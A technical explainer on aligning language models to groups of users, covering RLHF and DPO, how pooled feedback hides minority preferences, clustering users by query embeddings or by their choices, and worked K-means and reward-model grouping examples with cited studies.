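# Aligning language models to groups of users: clustering people by their queries and feedback, and the risk of splitting a model's values

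## What does it mean to align a model to a group of users?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then adjust it so that its answers suit the people who use it. This adjustment is part of what they call alignment. Developers usually combine feedback from many people to adjust a single model, which they serve to all users.

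Aligning a model to groups means sorting users into sets that seem to want similar things, then giving each set its own model, adapter (a small add-on to a model that otherwise stays fixed) or written instructions. A user group, or cluster, is any set of users that an algorithm treats as having similar preferences, whether or not they share an age or a country.

### How human choices train a model

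The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train the raw model to answer questions, using examples of questions with good answers. Then they collect people's choices between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its answers high scores.

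People usually compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, which is much easier than writing a good answer. Some companies pay labellers to do this under detailed instructions, and some show two answers to ordinary users during a chat. Labellers may use a finer scale, such as eight steps from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but developers commonly reduce each rating to a win or loss before training. The winning answer may still be incorrect, because it only has to be better than the other one.

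A reward model is typically a language model with an extra final layer that outputs a single number, the reward, for a given prompt and answer. To connect rewards with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rate chess players and sports teams:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change it. Training the reward model makes people's actual choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons.

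In the last step, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that scored well. The reward only approximates what people want, and optimizing it too hard yields answers that score well without being good. Developers therefore subtract from the reward a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the starting model. The optimal model multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one.

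Many developers skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to do this, DPO, which rearranges the last formula to express the rewards in terms of the best model. The reward of an answer is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model, plus a term that cancels out within a pair. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that developers can minimise directly on the pairs, without reinforcement learning.

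Preference tuning is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models on problems in mathematics and other fields where a program can check the answer. Those answers don't depend on who asks, so disagreement among users matters mainly in preference tuning, which Lambert associates with style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

### What pooled feedback hides

The Bradley-Terry formula gives each answer a reward but doesn't account for who is choosing. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and 70% of users choose A nine times in ten while the other 30% choose B nine times in ten. In the pooled feedback, A wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of comparisons. The best-fitting reward gap has a sigmoid of 0.66, so the gap is ln(0.66/0.34), which is also about 0.66. Fitting each group separately gives a gap of ln 9, about 2.2, favoring A for the first group and B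 for the second.

| Feedback used | Share of choices for A | Best-fitting gap, r(A) − r(B) | Answer that maximises the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (70% of users) | 90% | +2.2 | A |
| Minority (30% of users) | 10% | −2.2 | B |
| Everyone, pooled | 66% | +0.66 | A |

The pooled row doesn't show that there are two groups. Nobody here chooses A 66% of the time, but a population in which everyone did would produce the same gap. For that population, a model that always gave A would be a fair compromise.

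A model that maximises the pooled reward gives A to everyone. The penalty for drifting softens this less than one might hope. Suppose the starting model gave both answers equally often and β is 0.1. Dividing the gap by 0.1 raises the odds of 0.66 to 0.34 to the tenth power, so the tuned model gives A about 760 times as often as B. A lead of roughly two to one in the feedback has become near-total in the output. Majority users now get the answer they would have chosen nine times in ten, and minority users get theirs one time in ten. Two group-specific models would bring everyone to 90%. (The example is generous to group-specific models, since it takes for granted that somebody knows which user belongs where.)

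Collecting more feedback of the same sort doesn't help. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) points out that a single reward remains the wrong model for such data even with infinitely many samples. DPO replaces the explicit reward model with an implicit one, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that DPO has the same aggregation problem.

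Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but never reaches the reward model, including who the person is. They proved that standard training then combines conflicting preferences using a voting rule called the Borda count. In their hypothetical example, a company has a chatbot that helps high school students with college admissions, and it asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most of the customers come from wealthier families and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. Wealthier students gain slightly while poorer students lose advice they need about paying for college, but the comparisons record only which answer each student chose, not how much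 it mattered to them.

Users' preferences also differ in several separate respects, and each one reduces the share of users who agree with the majority on everything. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, imagines 60% of labellers who like direct answers and 40% who like careful caveats, and argues that a model trained on the average serves a typical user who may not exist. If users split 60/40 on each of three independent preferences, only 0.6³ of them, about 22%, agree with the majority on all three. A model that follows the majority therefore goes against the other 78% on at least one.

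Some disagreement between users is noise. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) faults the standard procedure for treating all variation between users as noise around one agreed ranking, but treating all of it as a difference in preferences would be just as wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists labeller fatigue and ambiguous prompts among the things that labels reflect, alongside expertise and disagreement about values. Grouping users by who was tired would gain nothing, so the case for groups depends on the same people repeatedly taking the same side.

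### From one model for all to one for each

*A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the target of a shared model as the mean, over all users, of the answers that each would prefer. If averaging over everyone is the problem, the obvious remedy is to give each person their own model, which avoids averaging across users. Group-specific models still average, but over fewer and more similar people.

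The main reason to align a model to groups rather than individuals is that one person gives too little feedback. Suppose a user mildly prefers brief answers and chooses them 60% of the time. Ten comparisons from this user will show a majority for long answers about one time in six, and a tie one time in five. A thousand comparisons from a hundred like-minded users will almost never show the wrong majority. But if twenty of the hundred want long answers, the group's model will be wrong for those twenty however much feedback is collected. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, describe this as a trade-off between bias (from lumping different people together) and variance (from fitting a model to little data). They propose clusters for cases where there is too little individual data to support a reward model for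 each user. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the same reason and observe that recommender systems had already used this approach. In robotics, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) similarly reports that with sparse feedback, pooling within clusters is steadier than learning about each individual first.

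Cost is the other reason, though a weaker one than it used to be. A model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes, so private copies for a million users would take up 16 petabytes. Guan and colleagues call the cost of full copies prohibitive. But an adapter has less than 1% as many parameters as the model it modifies, so a million adapters would take up less than 160 terabytes, which a large company could manage. Training them is still a burden. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that training for individuals requires a lot of data per user, risks overfitting to that user's quirks, and takes much more computing than putting the user's preferences into the prompt.

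Developers can also combine the levels. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) analyses a family of designs in which all users share one representation of answers and each user adds only a short list of weights, so everyone's feedback helps to learn the shared part. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) describes an earlier system that stacks a group adapter and an individual adapter on one base model.

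At least one small study has tested this compromise directly. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, split 21 labellers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts into two groups and trained a reward model for each. The reward model trained on the pooled data picked the summary that the labeller had preferred 52.1% of the time, against 53.2% and 52.7% for the two group models. Random guessing would have scored 50%. The gains are about one percentage point at most and have no error margins, so the experiment shows that the procedure can be carried out but is weak evidence that it helps.

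Grouping users requires a measure of how similar they are, which embeddings can provide. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or a person, chosen so that similar texts or people have similar numbers. A query embedding represents the meaning of what a user typed, and a user embedding represents the user, based on their queries, profile or feedback.

Clustering is any procedure that sorts such points into groups of near neighbours. It doesn't require naming the groups beforehand, though someone often has to choose how many there should be.

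Most of the theory assumes that all members of a cluster have identical preferences. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) makes this assumption but acknowledges that real members are only similar. A group-specific model is still shared, though by fewer people, so the 70/30 problem can recur within the group.

### Style, expertise and values

So far A and B could have been anything. It matters a good deal what they are.

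Some preferences are about style. Lambert gives the example of a user panicking about a presentation the next day. One possible answer is blunt advice to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, and another is warm sympathy followed by a suggestion to do a practice run and get some rest. People will differ over which they like, but the advice is nearly the same.

Preferences that come from expertise change what goes into an answer. Guan and colleagues suggest that a bioethicist asking about genetic editing would want efficacy figures and a discussion of off-target effects, while a member of the public would be better served by a comparison to an eraser that fixes mistakes in a recipe. The bioethicist might find the comparison useless without thinking it false.

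Users can also differ in their moral, political or religious values. (In reinforcement learning, "value" also means a numerical estimate of future reward.) Guan and colleagues give the example of a question about what happens after death. Their non-religious user prefers an account of brain activity and organ function, and their Christian user prefers one that presents death as a passage to eternal life. The Christian user may find the first answer irrelevant, and the non-religious user may think the second untrue. Gârbacea argues that nobody can average such preferences without imposing a particular system of values, and that a middle position may satisfy neither side. Giving each group its own answer avoids this averaging, but it also means that one company's product tells different people different things about what is true or right, a concern that hardly arises with formatting preferences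 such as bullet points.

In practice, preferences about style are hard to separate from values. Gârbacea suggests that a preference for answers that admit uncertainty, which looks stylistic, may express humility about knowledge as a value, and that a preference for confident answers may reflect a different attitude to authority. A reward model combines all of this into one number that doesn't show which kind of preference is behind it. An algorithm that sorts users by how much hedging they like could therefore be sorting them partly by their values, even if no one intended it.

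## How are users grouped by what they ask and how they write?

Chatbot companies have far more text from their users than ratings, so it is easiest to group people who write similar things. The standard method turns each user's text into an embedding and clusters the embeddings. People in the same cluster write about similar topics in similar ways, but they don't necessarily want similar answers.

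### Turning a history into a point

A developer collects each user's queries, or sometimes a profile or other writing such as reviews. A neural network called an embedding model then turns each text into an embedding, a list of usually several hundred or several thousand numbers. Developers usually measure how close two embeddings are by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

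Developers can influence the grouping by choosing what to embed. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in which a language model summarises each conversation and a second model embeds the summary. If the summaries cover the topic, two conversations about tax land close together, but if they cover the user's prompting style, a curt question about tax may land next to a curt question about football.

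Some systems group users without embedding their queries. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, clustered users in film-viewing records by age band, gender and occupation. They coded each category as 1 if it applied to a user and 0 if not. This coding makes all age bands equally far apart, so 18–24 is no closer to 25–34 than to the oldest band. It also makes two people with the same age band, gender and occupation identical, whatever films they like. For music, the team clustered text descriptions of the songs users had played. They treat both sets of clusters as preference groups, although only the music clusters are based on anything the users chose.

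A user with many texts has many embeddings, which the developer has to combine into one. *ClusterRAG* (2026), a method that supplements a user's own documents with those of similar users, averages them. In a simplified example, each embedding has only two numbers, one for how technical a query is and one for how formal. (In most real embeddings, no single number has such a clear meaning.) A user, Gia, asks casual cooking questions, with embeddings around (2, 2), and formal engineering questions, with embeddings around (7, 7). If Gia asks equally many of each, the average is around (4.5, 4.5), which doesn't resemble either kind of question.

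Developers can also give some texts more weight than others. The simplest way is to drop the old ones. *Beyond Relevance* (2025), a paper on recommendations, keeps a user's last 10 or 50 interactions. On one task in *MoF* (2026), a personalisation method, performance peaked at about 128 recent interactions, and longer histories brought no steady improvement. Relevance to the current request may matter more than age. *CUPID* (2025), a benchmark for preferences that vary with context, reports gains of 20 to 30 points when the model receives the past sessions that match the current context. This is an upper limit, because a deployed system would have to find those sessions itself. Developers can also train a network to combine the texts. PPlug, a method that *CARD* (2026) describes, trains a small network to turn a user's whole history into a single embedding and places it in front of the prompt,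 while the language model stays fixed.

*EpiPersona* (2026) uses a language model to separate lasting preferences, including values and social identity, from temporary ones, including style and immediate purpose. If style is temporary, grouping people by how they write may only group them by what they were doing at the time.

### Clustering six users

Most of these systems use K-means clustering. The developer picks the number of groups, k, and k starting centres. The algorithm assigns each user to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its users, and repeats both steps until no user changes group.

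Here are six users in the same two dimensions, with k = 2 and with Ana's and Cleo's positions as the starting centres:

| User | Position | Round 1: distance to (1, 2) and (3, 3) | Group | Round 2: distance to (1.5, 1.5) and (6, 6) | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1, 2) | 0 and 2.24 | casual | 0.71 and 6.40 | casual |
| Ben | (2, 1) | 1.41 and 2.24 | casual | 0.71 and 6.40 | casual |
| Cleo | (3, 3) | 2.24 and 0 | technical | 2.12 and 4.24 | casual |
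| Dev | (6, 6) | 6.40 and 4.24 | technical | 6.36 and 0 | technical |
| Eva | (7, 8) | 8.49 and 6.40 | technical | 8.51 and 2.24 | technical |
| Finn | (8, 7) | 8.60 and 6.40 | technical | 8.51 and 2.24 | technical |

Cleo is first grouped with Dev, Eva and Finn only because Cleo's own position served as that group's starting centre. After the first round, that centre moves to (6, 6), the average of the four positions, and Cleo is now closer to Ana and Ben's centre. Cleo joins their group in the second round, which ends with centres at (2, 2) and (7, 7). Nobody changes group in the third round, so the algorithm stops.

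No step increases the total of the squared distances between users and their centres, which here falls from 29 after the first round to 8 after the second. The algorithm therefore always stops, but an unlucky start can leave it with a poor grouping. Developers usually run it from several starts and keep the grouping with the lowest total.

### How many groups?

K-means will produce as many groups as it is told to. A common way to choose is the silhouette score, which compares a user's average distance to the other members of their own group (a) with their average distance to the members of the nearest other group (b):

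s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette score is close to 1 for a user well inside a group, about 0 for one on the border, and negative for one who would fit better in another group. Cleo's average distance is 2.24 to Ana and Ben and 5.68 to Dev, Eva and Finn, so Cleo scores (5.68 − 2.24) / 5.68 = 0.61. The average over all six users is 0.71. Putting Cleo alone in a third group would lower the average to 0.44 (a group of one scores 0 by convention), so two groups are better by this measure.

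Some number of groups, k, will always score best, even if the users don't fall into distinct groups. Tamkin and colleagues say their conversations form a continuum rather than well-separated clusters. They set k according to the size of the dataset, and it can reach many thousands. *Urania* (2025), which builds on a simplified version of Clio, aims for about 150 conversations per cluster, or roughly 6,700 clusters for a million conversations. Both choices determine how fine the grouping is. *ClusterRAG* avoids fixing k by using HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions of users, though HDBSCAN has settings of its own.

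Wang and colleagues tested whether 20 demographic groups, the number selected using the silhouette, was a useful choice. They trained a model to pick which of several films a user watched next, using between 1 and 50 groups. Accuracy was 73.0% with one group, 75.2% with five, 75.7% with 20 and 76.1% with 25, then fell to 74.1% with 50. The exact number hardly mattered between 5 and 25, but the groups themselves did, since random ones brought no gain. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups was smallest at 20, at 6.9 percentage points, and reached 26.9 points at 50. Part of that rise is probably chance, because the extremes of 50 small groups will lie further apart than those of 20 larger ones.

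### New users and users in between

A system places a new user by computing their embedding and finding the nearest cluster centre. Gia, at (4.5, 4.5), is 3.54 from both centres, so K-means would have to break the tie arbitrarily.

Partial membership avoids this. One common rule gives each group a weight proportional to e^(−d²/2s²), where d is the distance to the group's centre and s controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. With s = 3, Cleo belongs 84% to the casual group and 16% to the technical one, and Gia belongs half to each. An even blend still doesn't suit Gia, who wants casual answers about cooking and formal ones about engineering.

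Grouping conversations instead of people would handle this, as each of Gia's conversations could go to the group that fits it. Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use Claude and to detect misuse, sorts conversations by topic. In a test on 19,476 synthetic transcripts, it recovered the right topic category 94% of the time, and Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49. Clio was not built to personalise answers, so these results show only that sorting conversations by topic is accurate and cheap. For personalisation, the drawback is that the first message of a conversation may reveal little about who is asking.

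Many users have almost no history. In the public dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from anonymous models, only 115 of 13,383 users had made at least 25 comparisons. A system can initially treat such a user as a mixture of groups. *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild* (2026) does this for recommendations, using whatever background data is available on the newcomer. Suppose 60% of similar past users belonged to a group that liked an item 80% of the time, and 40% to one that liked it 30% of the time. The newcomer's estimated chance of liking the item starts at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60%, and their own reactions gradually replace this estimate.

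A system can instead ask users directly. *Beyond Relevance* has new users enter five keywords, embeds them and finds the nearest clusters of items. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, treat each person's reward as a weighted sum of shared base rewards and estimate the weights from 10 responses. Human judges preferred the resulting answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time. Users also seem to prefer being asked. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, surveyed 530 people, who rated the acceptability of methods that rely on explicit judgements at 74 out of 100 on average, against 53 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics or chat history.

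### Do similar queries go with similar preferences?

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) grouped the 115 active Chatbot Arena users, who had written an average of 59 different queries each, by writing style. It described each user's writing with 768 numbers, each standing for a stylistic attribute such as correct capitalisation. It then ran k-means, using the silhouette score to choose the number of groups, and found three: people who write in a formal and composed way, those who write in fragments, and those in between.

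The prediction test used individual users' data rather than the groups. A neural network took the 768 style numbers, plus 10 for the user's mix of topics, and predicted how that user would rate 20 language models. It was trained on 97 users and tested on the other 18. Predicting the average user's ratings for everyone gave a mean error of 0.688 standard deviations on Elo ratings (the system used in chess) and 0.510 on Bradley-Terry ratings. The network's error was 0.450 on both.

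Queries therefore seem to contain some information about preferences, but probably less than these figures suggest. Gârbacea and colleagues chose the network designs by their scores on the same 18 users, which inflates the result. Each user compared two of the 20 models on each of 59 queries, and so saw each model only about six times, which makes the ratings noisy. The study also doesn't report whether people in the same style group liked the same models, which developers of group-specific models would most want to know.

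Even when a user's history is informative, a language model may make little use of it. *APeB* (2026) measured how often models ranked first the item a user later chose. GPT-5.2 did so 23.8% of the time with no history and 24.7% with six past records from the same category. A recommender system trained on user histories gained substantially more, so the histories did contain useful information.

A shared model can learn some differences in users' preferences without grouping the users. Kirk and colleagues point out that people with different preferences tend to write different prompts, so a model trained on pooled feedback can learn to answer different kinds of prompts differently. For example, if lawyers ask about case law and like citations, the model can learn to give citations in answers about case law. Grouping users by their queries helps only if a user's past queries provide information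 about their preferences that the current query doesn't.

### The same question, opposite values

Two people might use the same words to ask what the law on abortion is in their state. One may want an answer that treats abortion as a right, and the other may want one that treats it as a wrong. Any embedding model will give the two queries the same embedding, because this difference isn't in the text.

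Embedding models predict people's preferences poorly even when people state their opinions. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) used 11 datasets from online deliberations, with 1,462 participants who had written down their views and rated other statements. For pairs of statements that a participant had rated differently, they checked whether the preferred one was closer to the participant's own text. It was closer 58% to 65% of the time with four ordinary embedding models, compared with 50% for guessing.

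They then made the test harder by having GPT-4o rewrite 875 of the participants' texts in two ways, once with the same opinion in different words and once with the opposite opinion in nearly the same words. The four models picked the text that agreed with the participant only 6% to 48% of the time. For example, one participant wrote that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. Changing "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place" produced a text with a cosine similarity of 0.87 to the original, while a paraphrase with the same opinion scored 0.82.

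The rewritten texts were designed to fool the models, so the 58% to 65% is a better guide to ordinary use. The harder test does suggest where that modest success comes from: people who agree tend to use similar words. Blair and colleagues divide the similarity between two texts into a part due to stance and a part due to everything else, such as wording and style:

similarity = stance part + remainder

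Cosine similarity gives equal weight to the part of an embedding that reflects stance and to the remainder, and when the two conflict, the remainder often determines the result. If participants' votes on a topic are available, one can learn which combinations of the embedding's numbers predict the votes, keep 20 of them, and measure distance using only those. This raised accuracy to 77.6% on the natural statements and 81.1% on the rewritten ones, which shows that the original embeddings contain information about stance that ordinary distances obscure. The correction also improved the clusters. On one platform, participants agreed more with comments from their own cluster than with those from other clusters, and the difference was larger with the corrected distances.

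In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) found a similar weakness when they asked models to fetch arguments for or against a claim. Despite explicit instructions, 39.7% of what Qwen3-Embedding-8B returned was on the right topic but took the wrong side. Further training cut this to 2%, but on another test set it raised the share of arguments that took the right side on the wrong topic from 5.6% to 12.9%.

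*Urania* clusters conversations with all-mpnet-base-v2, which scored 8.2% on the rewritten texts. That score hardly matters for a tool that summarises what people talk about, but it would matter a lot if a developer used such clusters to decide whose values a model should follow.

Embeddings can separate people by values when the text expresses those values. *A semantic embedding space based on large language models* (2024) embeds people's beliefs rather than their queries and finds that opposing camps form distinct clusters. Across 48 issues, the distance between the camps correlates at 0.63 with how far the political parties differ. People rarely state their beliefs so plainly in queries. A long query history might reveal them, but only through guesses about things like a user's religion.

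### Learning the embedding from choices

Instead of computing a user embedding from text, a developer can learn it from the user's choices between answers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, introduced a way to do this while training the language model. In one version, the model has K shared vectors v₁ to v_K, and each user has K weights:

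user embedding = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_Kv_K

The system places the embedding in front of the user's prompt, as if it were a few extra words. Training uses a version of DPO to adjust the shared vectors, each user's weights and the language model together to fit the users' choices. This amounts to ordinary clustering if each user has all their weight on a single vector, but otherwise users are treated as mixtures of the vectors.

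Sharing the vectors saves a lot of space. Suppose each embedding takes the place of ten words, with 4,096 numbers per word. Separate embeddings for 1,500 users would take about 61 million numbers, while ten shared vectors plus ten weights per user would take about 425,000.

In one test, Li and colleagues simulated ten users and gave each a separate embedding. Seven always preferred the longer of two summaries, and three always preferred the shorter. The model received no description of these preferences, but it learned to write long summaries for the seven and nothing for the other three, which is the optimal output for someone who always prefers the shorter text.

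The results on real feedback are less dramatic. Li and colleagues trained on PRISM, a dataset of conversations and ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, and had GPT-4o judge 76 pairs of answers as if it were the users. Compared with ordinary DPO, the personalised model won or tied 61.8% of the time with 10 shared vectors, 65.8% with 100, and 64.5% with a separate embedding for each user. The best and worst of these results differ by only three pairs, which is too few to show how many vectors are best or whether sharing them makes the answers worse.

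Kirk and colleagues later brought back 530 of the original participants to try such a model. They rated it 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale than a model trained on everyone's pooled feedback. Because these embeddings come from choices, two people who ask the same question can get different embeddings, which would be impossible using the text alone. Some methods, such as that of Park and colleagues, also use choices to form the groups. But someone who has never rated an answer gets a generic embedding, which Li and colleagues train on everybody's feedback, so their model is close to the shared one.

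## How can groups be found from feedback itself?

Developers can also group users by their choices between answers, regardless of what those users write about. The simplest method is to count how often two people agree, but this rarely works because chatbot users seldom compare the same pair of answers. A reward model avoids this problem because it can score any answer, and so predict a choice between any two. If a single reward model predicts two people's choices well, they probably want similar things, even if they have never seen the same answer.

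Developers need to know the groups to train a reward model for each one, but finding the groups requires those models. They usually start with rough reward models, then alternate between improving the groups and improving the models.

### One formula for groups and rewards

Park and colleagues combine both tasks in one objective. The developer picks the number of groups, K, and looks for the K reward models r₁ to r_K that maximise

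Σᵢ max_k Σⱼ ln P(choice j of user i, according to r_k)

The probability P comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. The inner sum is the log-likelihood of one user's choices under one reward model. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the better the model predicts that user's choices. The maximum assigns each user to the model that predicts their choices best, and the outer sum adds the resulting log-likelihoods across all users. With K = 1, this is ordinary training on pooled feedback.

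The K reward models share one network that turns each answer into m numbers. They differ only in the m weights that combine those numbers into a reward. Park and colleagues first train the shared network on all users' feedback, with separate weights for each user. They then freeze the network and search only for the groups and their weights.

### Four users and two reward models

Suppose users disagree only about length, and every comparison is between a short answer and a long one. A reward model can then be described by a single number, the probability of choosing the short answer. Model 1 starts at 0.8 and model 2 at 0.3.

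Hana picks the short answer in four comparisons out of five. Her log-likelihood is 4 ln 0.8 + ln 0.2 = −2.50 under model 1 and 4 ln 0.3 + ln 0.7 = −5.17 under model 2, so she joins group 1. Ivo has made only two comparisons and picked the short answer once. The log-likelihood is −1.83 under model 1 and −1.56 under model 2, so Ivo joins group 2 by a small margin.

Once everyone has a group, the algorithm refits each model to its members. In this example, the best fit is simply the share of short answers among the group's choices. Jun and Kim complete the table:

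| User | Short choices | Round 1: log-likelihood under 0.8 and 0.3 | Group | Round 2: log-likelihood under 0.70 and 0.29 | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 4 of 5 | −2.50 and −5.17 | 1 | −2.63 and −5.35 | 1 |
| Ivo | 1 of 2 | −1.83 and −1.56 | 2 | −1.56 and −1.59 | 1 |
| Jun | 3 of 5 | −3.89 and −4.33 | 1 | −3.48 and −4.43 | 1 |
| Kim | 1 of 5 | −6.66 and −2.63 | 2 | −5.17 and −2.60 | 2 |

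After the first round, group 1 has picked 7 short answers out of 10, and group 2 has picked 2 out of 7. Ivo now fits group 1 slightly better and moves there, without having made any new choices. Refitting puts the share of short answers at 0.67 for group 1 and 0.20 for group 2. Nobody moves after that, so the algorithm stops.

The total log-likelihood has risen from −10.58 to −10.14. It can't fall at any step, because users move only to models that predict their feedback better, and refitting a model never worsens its overall fit to its members' feedback. As with K-means on embeddings, an unlucky start can still lead to a poor grouping.

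Ivo's move shows how unstable membership is when there is little data. With the starting models, users join group 1 if they pick the short answer more than 56% of the time. Someone whose true preference is for short answers 80% of the time would have a 36% chance of landing in the wrong group after two comparisons, 6% after five and 1% after twenty. Similar groups are much harder to tell apart. If the models were at 0.6 and 0.5, a user who matched the 0.6 model exactly would still have a 27% chance of landing in the wrong group after 25 comparisons, and almost everyone in the Chatbot Arena data had made fewer than that.

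For language models, Park and colleagues propose a rougher version of this procedure that uses DPO. It starts by training K copies of the language model, each on the feedback of one randomly chosen user. In each round, it draws K users at random, moves each to the copy that best predicts their choices, and adjusts the copies slightly to fit those choices. After the last round, it assigns every user to a copy. Because each round involves only a few users and a partial adjustment, the total log-likelihood is no longer guaranteed to rise every round.

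The random start could also be a problem for small groups. If 90% of users belong to one group and K is 2, both starting users come from that group 81% of the time. The two copies might then divide the majority and never separate the minority from it.

### The cost of too many groups

The objective can't be used to choose K, because more groups always fit the existing choices at least as well. For the four users above, the best total is −11.75 with one model, −10.14 with two and −9.76 with a model for each person. Part of that improvement comes from fitting chance choices, such as the answer Ivo happened to pick in a single comparison.

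Theorem 3.4 of Park and colleagues describes the trade-off. It concerns how much reward users lose, on average, by getting their group's model instead of the best model for them personally. In simplified notation, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average loss ≤ C × (T + D² + E)^(1/4)

T = [ln(2K/δ) + mK ln(n/m)] / n

Here n is the number of comparisons per user, and C is a constant that depends on factors such as how large rewards can get. T is the error from limited data. It grows with the number of groups and shrinks as each user gives more feedback. D is the error from grouping unlike people together. It is the average, across users, of the largest difference any reward model has between its average log-likelihood on that user's choices and on the whole group's. D tends to fall as groups become smaller and more alike. E covers errors in the shared network and shrinks as the total amount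 of feedback grows.

Going from two groups to eight roughly quadruples T. Because of the fourth root, this raises the bound by about 41% at most, which a modest fall in D could offset.

T depends only on the number of comparisons per user, so it doesn't shrink as more people join each group, even though pooling feedback is the point of having groups. Park and colleagues also prove a bound for individual models that share the same network, and it improves faster with more feedback. Ignoring logarithms, halving the thin-data part takes about four times as many comparisons per user for individual models, but sixteen times as many for groups. They attribute the slower rate mainly to the proof having to cover every possible assignment of users to groups. Both bounds are upper limits on the loss, so they don't show whether groups or individual models are better. The theorem supports only the narrower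 point that the number of groups involves a trade-off.

The theorem also assumes that everyone's true reward has the form the method uses, a shared list of numbers with personal weights. Two versions of the shared network that give nearly the same rewards must be nearly the same network, apart from a rotation. The sample must be large enough for certain averages to come within 10% of their true values. The feedback must also cover the possible answers well enough that small errors in the reward never lead to a much worse model, whichever model the developer ends up with. For individual models, coverage matters only for the model used as the standard of comparison.

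The remaining assumption is that users' weights are diverse enough to cover all m directions. Users who fall into groups may not meet it. If m were ten and there were five groups with identical weights inside each, the weights could cover at most five directions. The theorem also applies only to the best solution of the objective, and the alternating procedure may stop at a worse one.

### Tests on people who judged summaries

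Park and colleagues tested the method on feedback from real people, using a public dataset in which labellers compared summaries of Reddit posts. They took the five labellers with the most comparisons and weighted them equally, using 5,373 comparisons from each for training and 1,238 for testing. They divided the five into two groups and measured how often the reward model scored the labeller's chosen summary higher.

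With LLaMA3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, both the group models and the individual models differed significantly from a single pooled model (p < 0.006). Park and colleagues conclude that grouping works. These models kept the first 70% of the language model's layers fixed and trained the rest. Individual models did worse when only a final layer was trainable, so the features the language model had already learned were apparently not enough to capture how these people differed.

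The experiment's main limitation is that it included only five people. Running each method three times on the same people gives little indication of whether others would benefit. The labellers also had over 5,000 comparisons each, whereas clusters are meant for users with little feedback.

Shashidhar and colleagues formed their groups differently, using 21 labellers from the same dataset. They trained a reward model together with an embedding for each labeller, grouped labellers with similar embeddings, and only then trained a reward model for each group. They found gains of about one percentage point at most. However, labellers couldn't move to the group whose model best predicted their feedback, so the study doesn't test the full alternating method.

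There is also little sign that the embeddings had found real groups. With eight numbers per labeller, Shashidhar and colleagues report two pairs of labellers with similarities of at least 0.8 in magnitude (0.80 and −0.88). But 21 labellers form 210 pairs, and random embeddings of that length would produce about two such pairs on average. The groups they tested came from embeddings of 16 numbers, where the similarities they highlight involve different pairs and range only from −0.38 to 0.45. Random embeddings would usually produce stronger ones. If the groups were close to random, that would help explain why separate reward models barely helped.

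### Small groups and sparse labels

When a group temporarily contains only one or two people, its reward model fits the noise in their feedback, which can then draw the wrong users into the group in the next round. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* introduces PREC, a method meant to prevent this.

PREC is meant for robots such as powered exoskeletons, which help people to walk. Medical exoskeletons have to pass software validation and clinical evaluation in the United States, and doing this separately for every user would be a heavy burden, which is a further reason to prefer groups to individual models. Each user marks short stretches of movement as good or bad, instead of comparing pairs. PREC first trains a shared network to predict how the robot's position and motion will change from one moment to the next. This training uses only the movements, so mistakes in the labels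 can't affect it.

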